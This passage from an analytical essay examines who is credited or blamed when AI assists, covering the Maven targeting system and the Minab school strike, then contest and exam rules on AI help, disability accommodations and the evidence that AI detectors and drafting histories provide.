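On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to begin work on rules for autonomous weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened the text, which leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement.

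The talks therefore have a deadline but no treaty mandate, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They concern weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but much of the military AI in use today recommends targets to people, who decide whether to attack. A rule that only required a human decision would change little about these systems.

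### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is software of this kind. It combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped identify priority targets and choose the weapons to use on them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help.

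That averages one target every 86 seconds across the whole operation, which is not the same as the time any one person had to think. If 50 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each could have spent 72 minutes per target, and some of the reviewing could have happened before the war.

Better evidence suggests that time was short. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, as saying that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check whether targets were legitimate, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

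On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT.

US databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base since about 2017, and the school had its own website. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), an analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system unconnected to the main targeting database. According to a critical letter published by Senator Kaine's office, the military still kept revalidating the school as a target.

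Accounts differ on how much the software contributed:

- Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven. They expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why they thought it would.
- Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the underlying data.
- Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.
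- Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

The first and last accounts are hard to reconcile if they concern the same software, since staff can't have both waited for a warning that never came and ignored the warnings they got. The accounts may concern different programs or different people. Whether staff received a warning matters for blame, because overriding a warning means knowingly taking a risk.

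The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by 26 November. KEYT reports that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April and that officials then wanted to examine the matter further. President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The mission found, in a passage Torpey quotes, that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

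On the facts reported so far, tracking failed. The people planning the strikes presumably had a strong reason not to hit a school, but the databases, the software and the reviewers produced the same target they would have if the building had still been a barracks. A reviewer with different information and the time to look at it might have helped, but another reviewer with the same outdated file wouldn't have. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team had reviewed the site.

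Whether tracing also failed depends on which account is right. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Palantir knew that Maven didn't check its data but considered the data the government's responsibility, while some of the staff using Maven thought it did check. That closely resembles the case of the programmers and the commanders. But if officials saw the warnings and went ahead anyway, at least some people understood the risk and their own part in it, and the strike traces back to them.

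After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. These features are an improvement, but they could lead staff to check less themselves. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

### Can an act be one's own without control?

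A person can lack control over something that is still her own act, so a loss of control is not by itself a reason to say that the machine acted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a driver who is too drunk to avoid an accident. He can't control the car properly at that moment, but he is still driving it, and his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

They also consider someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Suppose Amara tosses a coin to choose between a red kettle and a steel one, and it lands on red. She has no control over the result, but buying the red kettle is her own act, because she chose to settle the matter that way. One could say the same of a person who hands a choice to an unpredictable AI agent. The comparison holds if that person has listed the options and would accept any of them. It doesn't fit Greta's case, because a coin toss can't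 produce an option nobody listed, such as a forged court order.

A person can also have control over a system without its actions counting as their own. Tracking requires the system to follow human reasons but doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws rather than the driver's personal interpretation of them. If such a car refuses to go above 50 km/h on the way to the dentist, it is responding to the lawmakers' reasons and is in that respect under their control, but the trip is not their action. An officer who can veto a strike but took no part in planning it also has some control over it. If she carelessly lets it go ahead, she is accountable for failing to stop it, not for ordering it.

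An operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the opposite position to that officer. She carries out the strike, but she decides no more about it than Ines's assistant decides about a chess move. The strike belongs mainly to whoever decided she should press the button when the light goes on, although she may still be to blame for taking such a job.

Control therefore bears more directly on accountability than on attribution. If the reports about Minab are right, the people who ordered the strike believed they were attacking a military building, much as Davidson's officer believed he was torpedoing the *Tirpitz*. They intentionally attacked that building, which was a school, though they didn't intentionally attack a school. The failure of control helps explain why they attacked it and may affect how much each of them is to blame, but it doesn't make the strike Maven's action.

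## Rules for contests and prizes

A contest compares people, so its organisers have to decide which parts of the work entrants must do themselves. They can usually let someone or something else do the rest. This is why *Article 4* of FIDE's chess rules can allow a player an assistant to move the pieces, while *Article 11* forbids a player to receive advice through an earpiece.

Choosing a move is harder to separate from handling the pieces when the player is blind, because she has to feel the pieces to know the position. Players must move any piece they deliberately touch, and this rule would commit her to a move whenever she checked the board. FIDE therefore has her use a second board with a hole in every square and a peg under every piece. A piece counts as touched only when she lifts it out of its hole, so she can examine the position freely but still has to move a piece she has chosen.

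FIDE's policy for its online arena is cruder. It forbids "software assistance of any kind while a game is in progress". Taken literally, that includes a screen reader that reads out the position to a blind player, although the drafters were presumably thinking of chess engines.

### Automated keys in Counter-Strike

In many video games, physical execution is a large part of the skill being tested. Players of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 shoot less accurately while moving, so they stop quickly before firing by releasing one direction key and tapping the opposite one. Snap Tap, a feature of some keyboards, cancels the first key as soon as the second is pressed, so the player no longer has to time the release.

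In August 2024 Valve, the game's developer, banned such automation on its own servers. It called coordination and reaction time key to mastering the game, according to esports.gg. PC Gamer's *Valve says 'we've decided to draw a clear line'* quotes its warning to players suspected of "automating multiple player actions from a single game input". The largest tournament organisers followed, and GINX TV reports that one team had a map win taken away because a player had accidentally used Snap Tap. That seems harsh on the player, but Snap Tap had still supplied some of the skill that the match was comparing.

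Valve had earlier treated another trick differently. Throwing a grenade at the right moment of a jump was so fiddly that players wrote scripts for it. According to Valve's announcement, copied in Valerie's *Valve is cracking down on Snap Tap keyboards and more binds* (2024), the company made these throws reliable for everyone without a script. Valve thus stopped requiring one kind of timing while still requiring another. The choice may be arbitrary, but players at least know which skill they need.

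Valve's announcement made no exception for disabled players. Many of them use adaptive controllers, which replace the usual keys with large buttons, foot pedals or switches worked by the mouth. A pedal that fires a gun turns one input into one action, so the ban doesn't affect it. But a player who can work only two or three switches, and needs one of them to do several things, would break the rule. If her switch also gave her Snap Tap's perfect timing, her opponents could fairly object. An organiser could let her combine actions but add a short delay, so that the switch replaces the fingers she can't use but doesn't outperform other players' fingers.

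### Programming contests

Codeforces is one of the largest sites for timed programming contests. In 2024 its founder, MikeMirzayanov, announced a rule against AI help that "substitutes your own reasoning". Contestants could have AI translate a problem or complete routine code, but could not give it the problem and ask for a solution.

The Japanese site AtCoder is stricter in its algorithm contests. The rules in AtCoder (2025) ban generative AI during the contest, except to translate the problem. A contestant who uses a chatbot for this must paste in a fixed prompt that tells it not to summarise, since understanding the problem is part of the test. Anyone may use the exception without proving that they read Japanese poorly.

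AtCoder also bans AI code completion in these contests, because a programmer can type a comment describing what she wants and let the software write the code. But it allows certain completion tools in its short "heuristic" contests, where people keep improving an imperfect solution. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that these contests require much more code, and that the approved tools don't yet do much of the thinking.

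A contest can also change which uses of AI it allows while still testing the same skill. AtCoder used to allow most uses of AI in heuristic contests, and its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* described AI as a support for human creativity. By August 2026, models could develop ideas and improve their own solutions from the problem statement alone, so AtCoder banned chatbots from the short contests. But it doesn't want to keep tightening the rules. It is considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, partly because contestants with more money can now buy better models. The service would give everyone the same help, as Valve's change to grenade throws did.

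Organisers of online contests can't enforce these rules very well. Someone replying under the Codeforces announcement conceded that the site couldn't tell whether a contestant was working alone or with a large team. LakeCTF, a hacking contest, bans language models altogether, including autocomplete, in *The no-LLM policy*. Its organisers complain that the best strategy has become to improve one's AI agents instead of learning to hack. Building a good agent takes skill too, but it is a different skill from hacking, so a contest that includes both hackers and agent builders no longer tests them on the same thing.

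### Races that compare devices as well as people

At the Cybathlon, which the Swiss university ETH Zurich first held in 2016, disabled people called pilots compete with assistive devices such as powered arms and wheelchairs. The event is meant to encourage better devices, so the organisers want a better device to win. For the first event, they planned separate medals for the pilot and the device's developer, which is a sensible way to divide the credit.

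In the brain-computer interface race, a paralysed pilot sends commands to a figure in a computer game, a job the device may not take over. In the 2016 game, the figure moved forward by itself, but the right command at the right moment sped it up and a wrong one slowed it down. Teams had to filter out signals from the eyes and muscles because steering by blinking would have shown a different ability.

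### Films, songs and a withdrawn prize

Arts prizes face a harder problem because it is less clear what they compare. For the Oscars held in March 2026, the Academy's rules stated that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". This leaves the judgment almost entirely to voters, who see the finished film and may know little about how it was made.

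Under rules the Recording Academy introduced in 2023, a work with no human authorship can't win a Grammy. If a work includes AI material, the human contribution has to be meaningful and relevant to the category. A song with a human melody and an AI voice could therefore compete for songwriting but not for vocal performance. In 2025 the Beatles' "Now and Then" won a Grammy for rock performance. AI had separated John Lennon's voice from an old recording, but Lennon had done the singing.

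Some prizes have rules about how an entry is made, which apply even when the AI's part is small. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including game of the year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The studio had told the organisers that it used no generative AI, then confirmed that it had used some for artwork during production. The images were leftover placeholders that it had already replaced, so they can hardly have decided who won. The case for withdrawing the prizes is that the studio had broken a rule of entry, and that other studios may have avoided AI to comply with it.

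### A conference that asks authors to explain their proofs

Research is partly a contest, because conferences accept a limited number of papers and universities use those papers to decide whom to hire. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. According to its committee's policy paper, AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding them.

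The committee lets authors, reviewers and committee members use language models and expects them to say how they did so. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five. This cap affects only the most prolific people, which may be why the number of submissions still passed the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought likely. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work.

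The video shifts the question from who found a proof to who understands it, which is much easier to check. Nobody can tell from a finished proof who thought of it, and by then it is too late to test how the result would have changed if the author or the AI had known something different. But an expert can often tell whether a speaker knows why the main step works. Authors also have less reason to hide their use of AI if admitting it doesn't get the paper rejected.

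Understanding is arguably the goal of mathematics. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics succeeds when it helps people think more clearly about mathematics. But when OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. A computer had checked some of them. A prize for solving open problems should probably still go to such a proof, but a conference can reasonably wait until someone can explain it in a talk.

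The video can't measure discovery. Suppose one researcher spends two years finding a proof, while another gets an equally good one from a model in an afternoon and spends two weeks learning it. Both can make a good video, because following a proof is usually far easier than finding it. The video sets a minimum standard for authors but is little help in deciding which of them deserves more credit. A hiring committee that counts the two papers equally is not comparing the researchers' ability to find proofs.

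A recording is also a fairly weak test of understanding. An author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and her co-authors need not appear. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, cites advice from a group of theory faculty that departments should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and probe the candidate's understanding, for instance in a talk at a blackboard. In a live talk, unlike a recording, someone can interrupt with a question.

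STOC's documents are inconsistent about how much the video matters. The policy paper states that the committee mainly evaluates the paper. The video instructions don't require reviewers to watch the video, yet allow them to reject a paper solely for a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. This could hurt a brilliant author with a severe stammer. The instructions also require an author, not an AI, to give the presentation, but don't make clear whether an author may speak through a synthetic voice. The call for papers lets authors email the chair to request an exception, so the outcome for these authors depends largely on the chair.

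### Do bans on AI exclude disabled people?

In 2024, NaNoWriMo, an American charity that challenged people to write a 50,000-word novel each November, declined to condemn the use of AI. It argued that a blanket condemnation would ignore "classist and ableist issues", because some people need help to write and some can't afford to pay a human for it.

Many writers were furious, and disabled writers were among the sharpest critics. The novelist Laura Elliott called the argument itself ableist. Critics objected that the argument treats disabled people as unable to be creative without a machine, when many have written books without one, and uses them as an excuse for a technology they never asked for.

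This is a good objection to speaking for disabled writers as a group, but it doesn't show that no disabled writer needs AI. A novelist with chronic pain and a novelist who can't form sentences need different things. The charity's argument has a similar weakness. It's true that some people need help, but it doesn't follow that they need everything a chatbot can do. Dictation software and software that invents the plot both help a writer, but only the second threatens what a novel is supposed to show.

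NaNoWriMo was also an odd place for this dispute because everyone who reached 50,000 words won. Nobody lost a prize to a person using AI, so there was little reason to ban it. A contest with one winner has a stronger reason to restrict help. Concerns about money can support either allowing or restricting AI. NaNoWriMo was thinking of people who can't afford an editor, whom a cheap chatbot can help, while AtCoder worries that people who can't afford the best AI will be at a disadvantage.

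### Ban, exemption, disclosure or separate categories

Banning AI is the most direct way to keep the comparison between contestants fair, if they obey the ban. But a ban often forbids small kinds of help along with large ones, as LakeCTF's ban on autocomplete does.

An individual exemption keeps the ban for most people and lifts it for those who need the help. Organisers then have to examine medical evidence and decide what the exemption covers, which a doctor can't tell them.

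Disclosure avoids both problems by permitting the help and asking entrants to describe it. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, used to prohibit AI-generated text. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may use it for the 2027 conference if they disclose it and take full responsibility. The machine-learning conference AISTATS requires a statement even from authors who used no AI, so a missing statement can't be taken to mean that none was used. But Fortnow predicts that once people use disclosures to judge a researcher, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Disclosure is most reliable when the stakes are low, which they rarely are in a contest.

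Separate categories let people compete against others who used similar amounts of AI help. AtCoder plans a "Human Only" and a "With AI" division for its long heuristic contests. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, suggests up to four classes of paper, from no AI to AI as the main contributor. Authors who claim that AI played a minor part would have to declare that a human who had done as much would not deserve to be a co-author. The comparison with a human is clever because people tend to give an AI less credit than a colleague for the same share of the work.

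Categories still rely on honest entries, and people can cheat by passing off AI work as human or human work as AI. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of a photography competition and won a prize. The organisers disqualified him because the photograph was not made with AI.

### A story by a writer with aphasia

Marta published short stories until a stroke left her with aphasia, an impairment of language that can leave much of a person's other thinking intact. She knows what happens in her new story and usually recognises the word she wants, but she often can't produce it. A secretary would be little use, because she can't dictate sentences either. For the opening, she types "husband drown. wife mend thing for fish. every night. son not know." A language model could help her in three ways:

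| What the model does | Result | Prize for storytelling | Prize for prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests words for "thing for fish" | Marta picks "net" from "net, hook, rod" | Allow | Allow |
| Turns her notes into plain sentences | "Her husband has drowned. Every night she mends the net. Her son doesn't know." | Allow | Refuse |
| Writes the passage | "Every night she mended the drowned man's net, and told the boy it was for spring." | Refuse | Refuse |

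The third version is the best, but the model invented the lie about spring, from which the reader learns something new about the mother. The second version adds no events, but somebody still had to build the sentences, and that is much of what judges compare when awarding a prize for prose. In the first version, Marta chooses the word, and other writers can already get similar help from a thesaurus.

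A total ban on AI help would exclude Marta even if she used only the first kind. An exemption would let her enter, but the organisers couldn't tell from a letter confirming her aphasia which kind of help in the table to allow. If they allowed the third kind, the judges would be comparing a model's sentences with the other entrants'.

Disclosure could work against Marta if it included why she used AI. Judges who normally read entries without names would learn that one author had had a stroke, and might raise her score out of sympathy or lower it out of suspicion. She could disclose only the help, for instance that a model suggested single words and she chose among them. A category for AI-assisted stories would admit her without medical evidence, but she would compete against people who let a model write everything. A category for disabled writers would avoid that problem, though she may not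 want to compete only against them.

The best rule for Marta probably wouldn't mention disability. A storytelling prize could allow every entrant the first two kinds of help and forbid the third, much as AtCoder lets everyone translate the problem. It could also ask finalists for their notes and drafts, and Marta's would show fairly clearly what came from her. Dishonest entrants could forge these, but they could break a total ban just as easily.

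If the organisers still had doubts, an interview like STOC's video would be a poor way to settle them, because Marta might understand every line of her story and still be unable to explain it. They could instead show her several possible next scenes and ask her to point to the one that belongs.

The organisers of a prize for prose can reasonably be stricter and refuse the second kind of help even to Marta, who may then be unable to finish a story for it. The rule would exclude her, but her need for the help doesn't remove the reason for it. The organisers should at least announce that they are judging the sentences, so that she can choose another prize before spending months on her entry.

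## Rules for exams and coursework

The jury for a prose prize can turn Marta away because she can enter a different contest, but a pupil who has trouble writing still needs her qualifications. Exam boards, unlike a prize jury, can also withhold the marks for one skill and award the rest.

A grade is a claim about what a student can do, and people rely on it without having seen her take the exam. A university that sees an A in physics assumes that the applicant can do physics. That claim is still true if she had help but did the physics herself, and it is false to the extent that a helper did the physics for her, however badly she needed the help.

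### Scribes and readers

The UK's largest exam boards share rules through the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ). The 2025–26 edition of JCQ's *Access Arrangements and Reasonable Adjustments* allows a candidate whose impairment seriously affects her writing to dictate her answers to a scribe. When she explains why a falling skydiver reaches a steady speed, for example, the scribe writes down her explanation and may draw a graph if she specifies every part of it. The scribe may not supply facts, suggest which question to do next, or indicate that an answer is complete, since judging when she has said enough is part of knowing the physics.

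GCSE history, which pupils usually take at 16, includes some marks for spelling, punctuation and grammar. A candidate who uses a scribe earns those marks only if she dictates the spelling and punctuation. In foreign-language writing exams, she has to dictate every word letter by letter, because spelling can show grammar, such as the tense of a verb. JCQ gives the example of a candidate with cerebral palsy who can't use his hands and whose speech is indistinct. He gets a scribe in every subject except foreign languages, where spelling out each word would be too difficult. He needs a scribe as much in French as in physics, but a scribe who chose the French spellings would be doing part of what the exam tests. Eye-gaze technology, which JCQ mentions for a candidate with a brain injury, might let him pick the letters himself.

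People who read the exam paper aloud have similar limits. If a candidate with a vision impairment asks whether a shape has five sides and is a pentagon, the reader may say how many sides it has but not whether it is a pentagon.

JCQ's treatment of reading tests is harder to defend. A person may read an English literature paper to a candidate, because the examiners are assessing her response to the text. In a paper that tests reading, only a computer may read the text to her. JCQ says this is because software lets her meet the reading standard independently. That is a reasonable concern up to a point, since a human reader can hint at the meaning by stressing a word. But JCQ also bans human readers from foreign-language reading papers because they would turn the task into a listening test, and a computer voice does that just as much. A deaf candidate who relies on lip-reading can use neither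 a human reader nor a computer, and gets up to 50 percent extra time instead.

Between 18.0 and 27.7 percent of students in England had at least one access arrangement in 2024–25, according to *Access arrangements for GCSE, AS and A level*. Most of them had extra time, and for them the claim is true only if the exam isn't testing speed.

### The American "best ensure" rule

In US law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *28 CFR Part 36 Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2010) requires private bodies that run exams for professional licences and similar purposes to "best ensure" that a disabled candidate's results reflect her ability and not her impairment. A law exam, for example, shouldn't test eyesight. The rule makes an exception where the exam is meant to measure the impaired skill, as in a sight test for pilots.

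Stephanie Enyart, a legally blind law graduate, wanted to take two of California's licensing exams on a computer with ZoomText, which magnifies the screen, and JAWS, which reads it aloud. The State Bar of California did not object, according to Silverman's 2011 appeal opinion in *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners*. But the National Conference of Bar Examiners refused because it feared that hackers could reach the questions, according to the ABA Journal's *9th Circuit Rules Blind Law Grad Can Use Computer Aids*. It offered her Braille, a live reader, an audio recording and enlarged type instead.

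The appeal judges held that "best ensure" was the right standard and that Enyart should have her software. The examiners objected that everyone else covered by the disability law need only provide *reasonable* accommodations. In October 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear the examiners' appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Conference of Bar Examiners v. Enyart*. The trial court later decided the remaining dispute in her favour without a trial, in *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners et al*.

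"Best" applies to the accuracy of the result, not to the candidate's chance of passing, so it is less generous than it sounds. Software that flagged Enyart's wrong answers would greatly improve her chance of passing, but it would make her result less accurate. When JAWS reads out a question about contracts, she still has to know contract law to answer it.

A dyslexic woman who needed to pass a state test to become a certified teacher lost a similar case, *Falchenberg v. New York State Department of Education* (2008). She could dictate her essay but wanted to be excused from specifying spelling and punctuation. The test measured written English, and the court held that excusing her from this would fundamentally alter the test.

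### What exam boards and universities allow

JCQ treats AI in coursework much as it treats a scribe who does the spelling. Under JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), a student may use AI if she names the tool, keeps a copy of what it produced and explains how she used it. She gets no credit for anything the AI did that the marks are meant to reward. If she hides it, she commits malpractice and can lose the whole qualification. (The Exams Office, a support service for schools, lists a newer edition that took effect in September 2026.)

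This keeps the grade accurate without punishing the student who discloses. But she is certain to lose marks by disclosing, while a student who hides the help loses nothing unless someone notices. Ian Bauckham, the head of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, acknowledged in March 2026 that relatively few cases are detected (Bauckham, *Letter to Exam Board CEOs*). That could mean that few students cheat or that few get caught. In November he warned that students could lose an entire A-level or GCSE for undisclosed AI help with coursework (Tes, *Ofqual*, 2026).

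One student in JCQ's list of past cases had asked ChatGPT about questions they didn't understand, and argued that this was no different from asking a teacher. The comparison is fair, but a teacher who wrote the student's answers would also have broken the rules. In another case, an A-level art student researched in their own language and used the translation tool DeepL to put the research into English for a sketchbook. The exam board gave the component zero marks. The student hadn't acknowledged the tool, which is a reasonable ground for a penalty. The board also found it unclear which ideas were the student's own. Translation can shift meanings, but it doesn't usually supply ideas, and comparing the English with the original would show whether it had.

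JCQ allows no AI tools in written exams, but it allows some software as a disability accommodation. A candidate who qualifies for a scribe may use a spellchecker or predictive text instead, but then forfeits the marks for spelling, punctuation and grammar. To qualify because of dyslexia, a candidate usually needs a spelling score of 84 or less, where 100 is average, and must misspell some words so badly that they are unrecognisable. Predictive text on many phones already offers whole phrases, so a permission meant for spelling could come to cover some of the writing.

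In its March 2026 *Supplementary guidance*, JCQ also removed wording about arrangements that prepare candidates for the workplace. It explained that adjustments exist to remove barriers, so that candidates can show what they know. A pupil therefore can't claim the use of AI in an exam on the ground that they expect to use it in every future job.

Some assessments test students' ability to use AI. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) accepts that access to AI may be necessary in these cases, and warns that cutting off the internet can stop students from showing their research skills.

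Many universities state how much AI students may use in each assignment. A widely used model is the AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins and colleagues published in 2024. In its original version, level 1 allows no AI, level 2 allows it for ideas and structure, level 3 for editing, level 4 for completing parts of the task that the student then evaluates, and level 5 for everything. The scale is easy to explain, but it ranks help by amount, and whether a grade reflects the student's ability depends on the kind of help. At level 2, a student may have AI plan her history essay but not correct her spelling, even though most history essays are meant to test planning more than spelling.

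The University of Sydney has a simpler system with two categories of assessment. Students take "secure" assessments under supervision, and may generally use AI in "open" ones. The university no longer sets rules that nobody can enforce, but it has to rely on the secure assessments to find out what each student can do alone.

### Two students who went to court

Pupils at Hingham High School in Massachusetts could use AI to find topics and sources for a history project. One pupil and his partner went further and pasted text from Grammarly, a writing tool, into the script for a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. The school gave him zero for the notes and the script, and a Saturday detention. His parents sued, and in *Harris v. Adams* the court refused to order the school to raise his grade or clear his record while the case continued (Levenson, 2024, *Memorandum and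 Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

The school had several kinds of evidence:

- Turnitin, a service that checks for copied and AI-written text, had flagged the script.
- The document's revision history showed large pasted blocks and about 52 minutes of work. Other students had spent seven to nine hours.
- The script cited books that don't exist, including one by "Doe, Jane".
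- The pupil admitted copying from Grammarly and described the prompt he had used.

The Turnitin flag was the least important of these, since the school could have proved its case without it. The parents argued that the handbook didn't mention AI. Levenson answered that it banned "unauthorized use of technology", and that the pupil had attended a lesson on when to use AI and how to cite it.

The head of social studies gave three reasons for calling this cheating. The pupil had gained an unfair advantage over students who didn't use AI, had used unauthorised technology, and had passed off another author's language as his own. The last reason best explains why the grade would have been false. His teacher would have given the script 24 out of 30 on quality alone, but he would have earned those marks for Grammarly's writing at least as much as for his own.

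In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, New York judge Marber (2026) ruled for Orion Newby, an autistic student in a support programme at Adelphi University. Newby had written a history essay with help from one of its tutors. Turnitin rated the essay 100 percent AI-generated, his professor reported him, and the university ordered him to attend a workshop on plagiarism. Newby denied using AI and sent the results of two other detectors, which had rated the essay as human. In court, Adelphi also relied on the professor's ten years of experience and his reading of the essay, according to Newsday.

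Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record, without deciding whether Newby had used AI. Adelphi had not considered Newby's detector results or let him bring an adviser, and the official who issued the finding also handled the appeal. Marber also thought that an email from the professor had undermined the accusation. That reason is weaker, because the professor advised Newby to appeal and mostly expressed surprise that the university hadn't made its own decision, but didn't write that he had been wrong.

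Newby's lawsuit argued that tutoring contributed to the polished style that Turnitin flagged, according to The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*. His family described him spending hours with tutors refining his essays sentence by sentence. If that is right, the detector flagged the effects of help that the university itself had provided. The dispute over AI did not address whether essays tutored this closely were still his own work, although a tutor who goes through every sentence can supply as much of an essay as software can.

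### What detectors, drafts and conversations can prove

AI detectors vary widely in accuracy. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that one commercial detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, in passages of medium length or longer, while an open-source detector did badly. The general claim that detectors don't work is therefore out of date, but a school has to know how accurate its own detector is on writing like its students'.

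Even a good detector can produce many false accusations if cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. A university runs 1,000 essays through it:

| AI-written essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | about 10 | about 1 in 6 |
| 300 | 270 | 7 | about 1 in 40 |

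Ofqual advises exam boards to treat AI detectors as sources of evidence and not as "sole determinants". JCQ suggests using more than one detector, but two detectors that look for the same patterns may make the same mistakes, so a second flag can be weaker evidence than it seems.

An AI detector also analyzes wording, which may not be what the grade measures. It may flag a student who works out her own argument and has AI polish the sentences, but miss one who takes the whole argument from a chatbot and rewrites it in his own words.

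A drafting history gives better evidence of how the words got into the document. The English classes at Hingham had to write in a shared online document for this reason. But a student can cheat by retyping a chatbot's essay, and an honest student who drafts on paper or in another program may paste in large blocks of text. The most convincing histories show a student changing her mind, for instance by dropping a claim and reworking the paragraphs that depended on it.

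Teachers can also ask students about their work. Western University's *AI and Authorship in Assessment* suggests asking whether "the human can account for this" instead of whether the human or the AI produced the text. That test works if the grade is supposed to certify understanding. But as with STOC's video, a good explanation doesn't show who wrote the essay, and some students, like Marta, can't explain work they understand.

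A teacher can get closer to the message-passing test by giving the student a new source in a supervised room and asking how it changes her argument. A student who built the argument should be able to adapt it. Teachers don't have time to do this for every essay. Ofqual has promised more scrutiny of plans for written coursework in reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

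### Do students learn less from an AI draft?

Coursework is supposed to teach as well as test, and Bauckham objects in his letter that AI deprives students of that learning. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small, and the gap narrowed in later sessions, when participants knew what to expect. Also, people who can't quote their essay may still have learned the subject.

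Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affected learning among nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey who were practising maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without one, but did 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The result suggests that students learn less when the tool does the part they were supposed to practise, though maths practice differs from essay writing. A student who uses a spellchecker on a history essay probably misses some spelling practice but still learns nearly as much history.

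### One essay, two students

Farah is dyslexic and Owen isn't. Both write coursework on why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, Britain's taxes on imported grain, in 1846. Most of the marks are for the argument and how well the student organises it, and a few are for spelling. Both students use the same AI tool in the same three ways.

| What the tool does | Necessity | Advantage | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
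| Corrects "the goverment feered famin" | Farah needs it, Owen doesn't | Makes up for Farah's dyslexia, saves Owen some proofreading | The point is the student's, the spelling is the tool's |
| Puts the Irish famine first and groups the other causes after it | Farah may need some help with this, Owen doesn't | Hard to judge for Farah, a gain for Owen | The order is the tool's |
| Adds that the famine gave the prime minister an excuse for a change he already wanted | Neither needs it | Both gain | The idea is the tool's |

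The two students often differ in how much they need the help and how much advantage it gives them, but never in whether the work is their own. Farah has a much better claim than Owen to the spelling help, but once both have used it, their essays are equally good evidence of what they know about the Corn Laws and equally poor evidence of how well they spell. The teacher should mark both arguments in full and give neither student the marks for spelling. Since Owen loses those marks too, there is little reason to forbid him the tool in coursework.

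Neither student should get credit for the point about the prime minister. Farah's dyslexia may have slowed her reading, which is a good reason to give her more time or have software read the sources aloud, but not to credit her with an interpretation she didn't think of.

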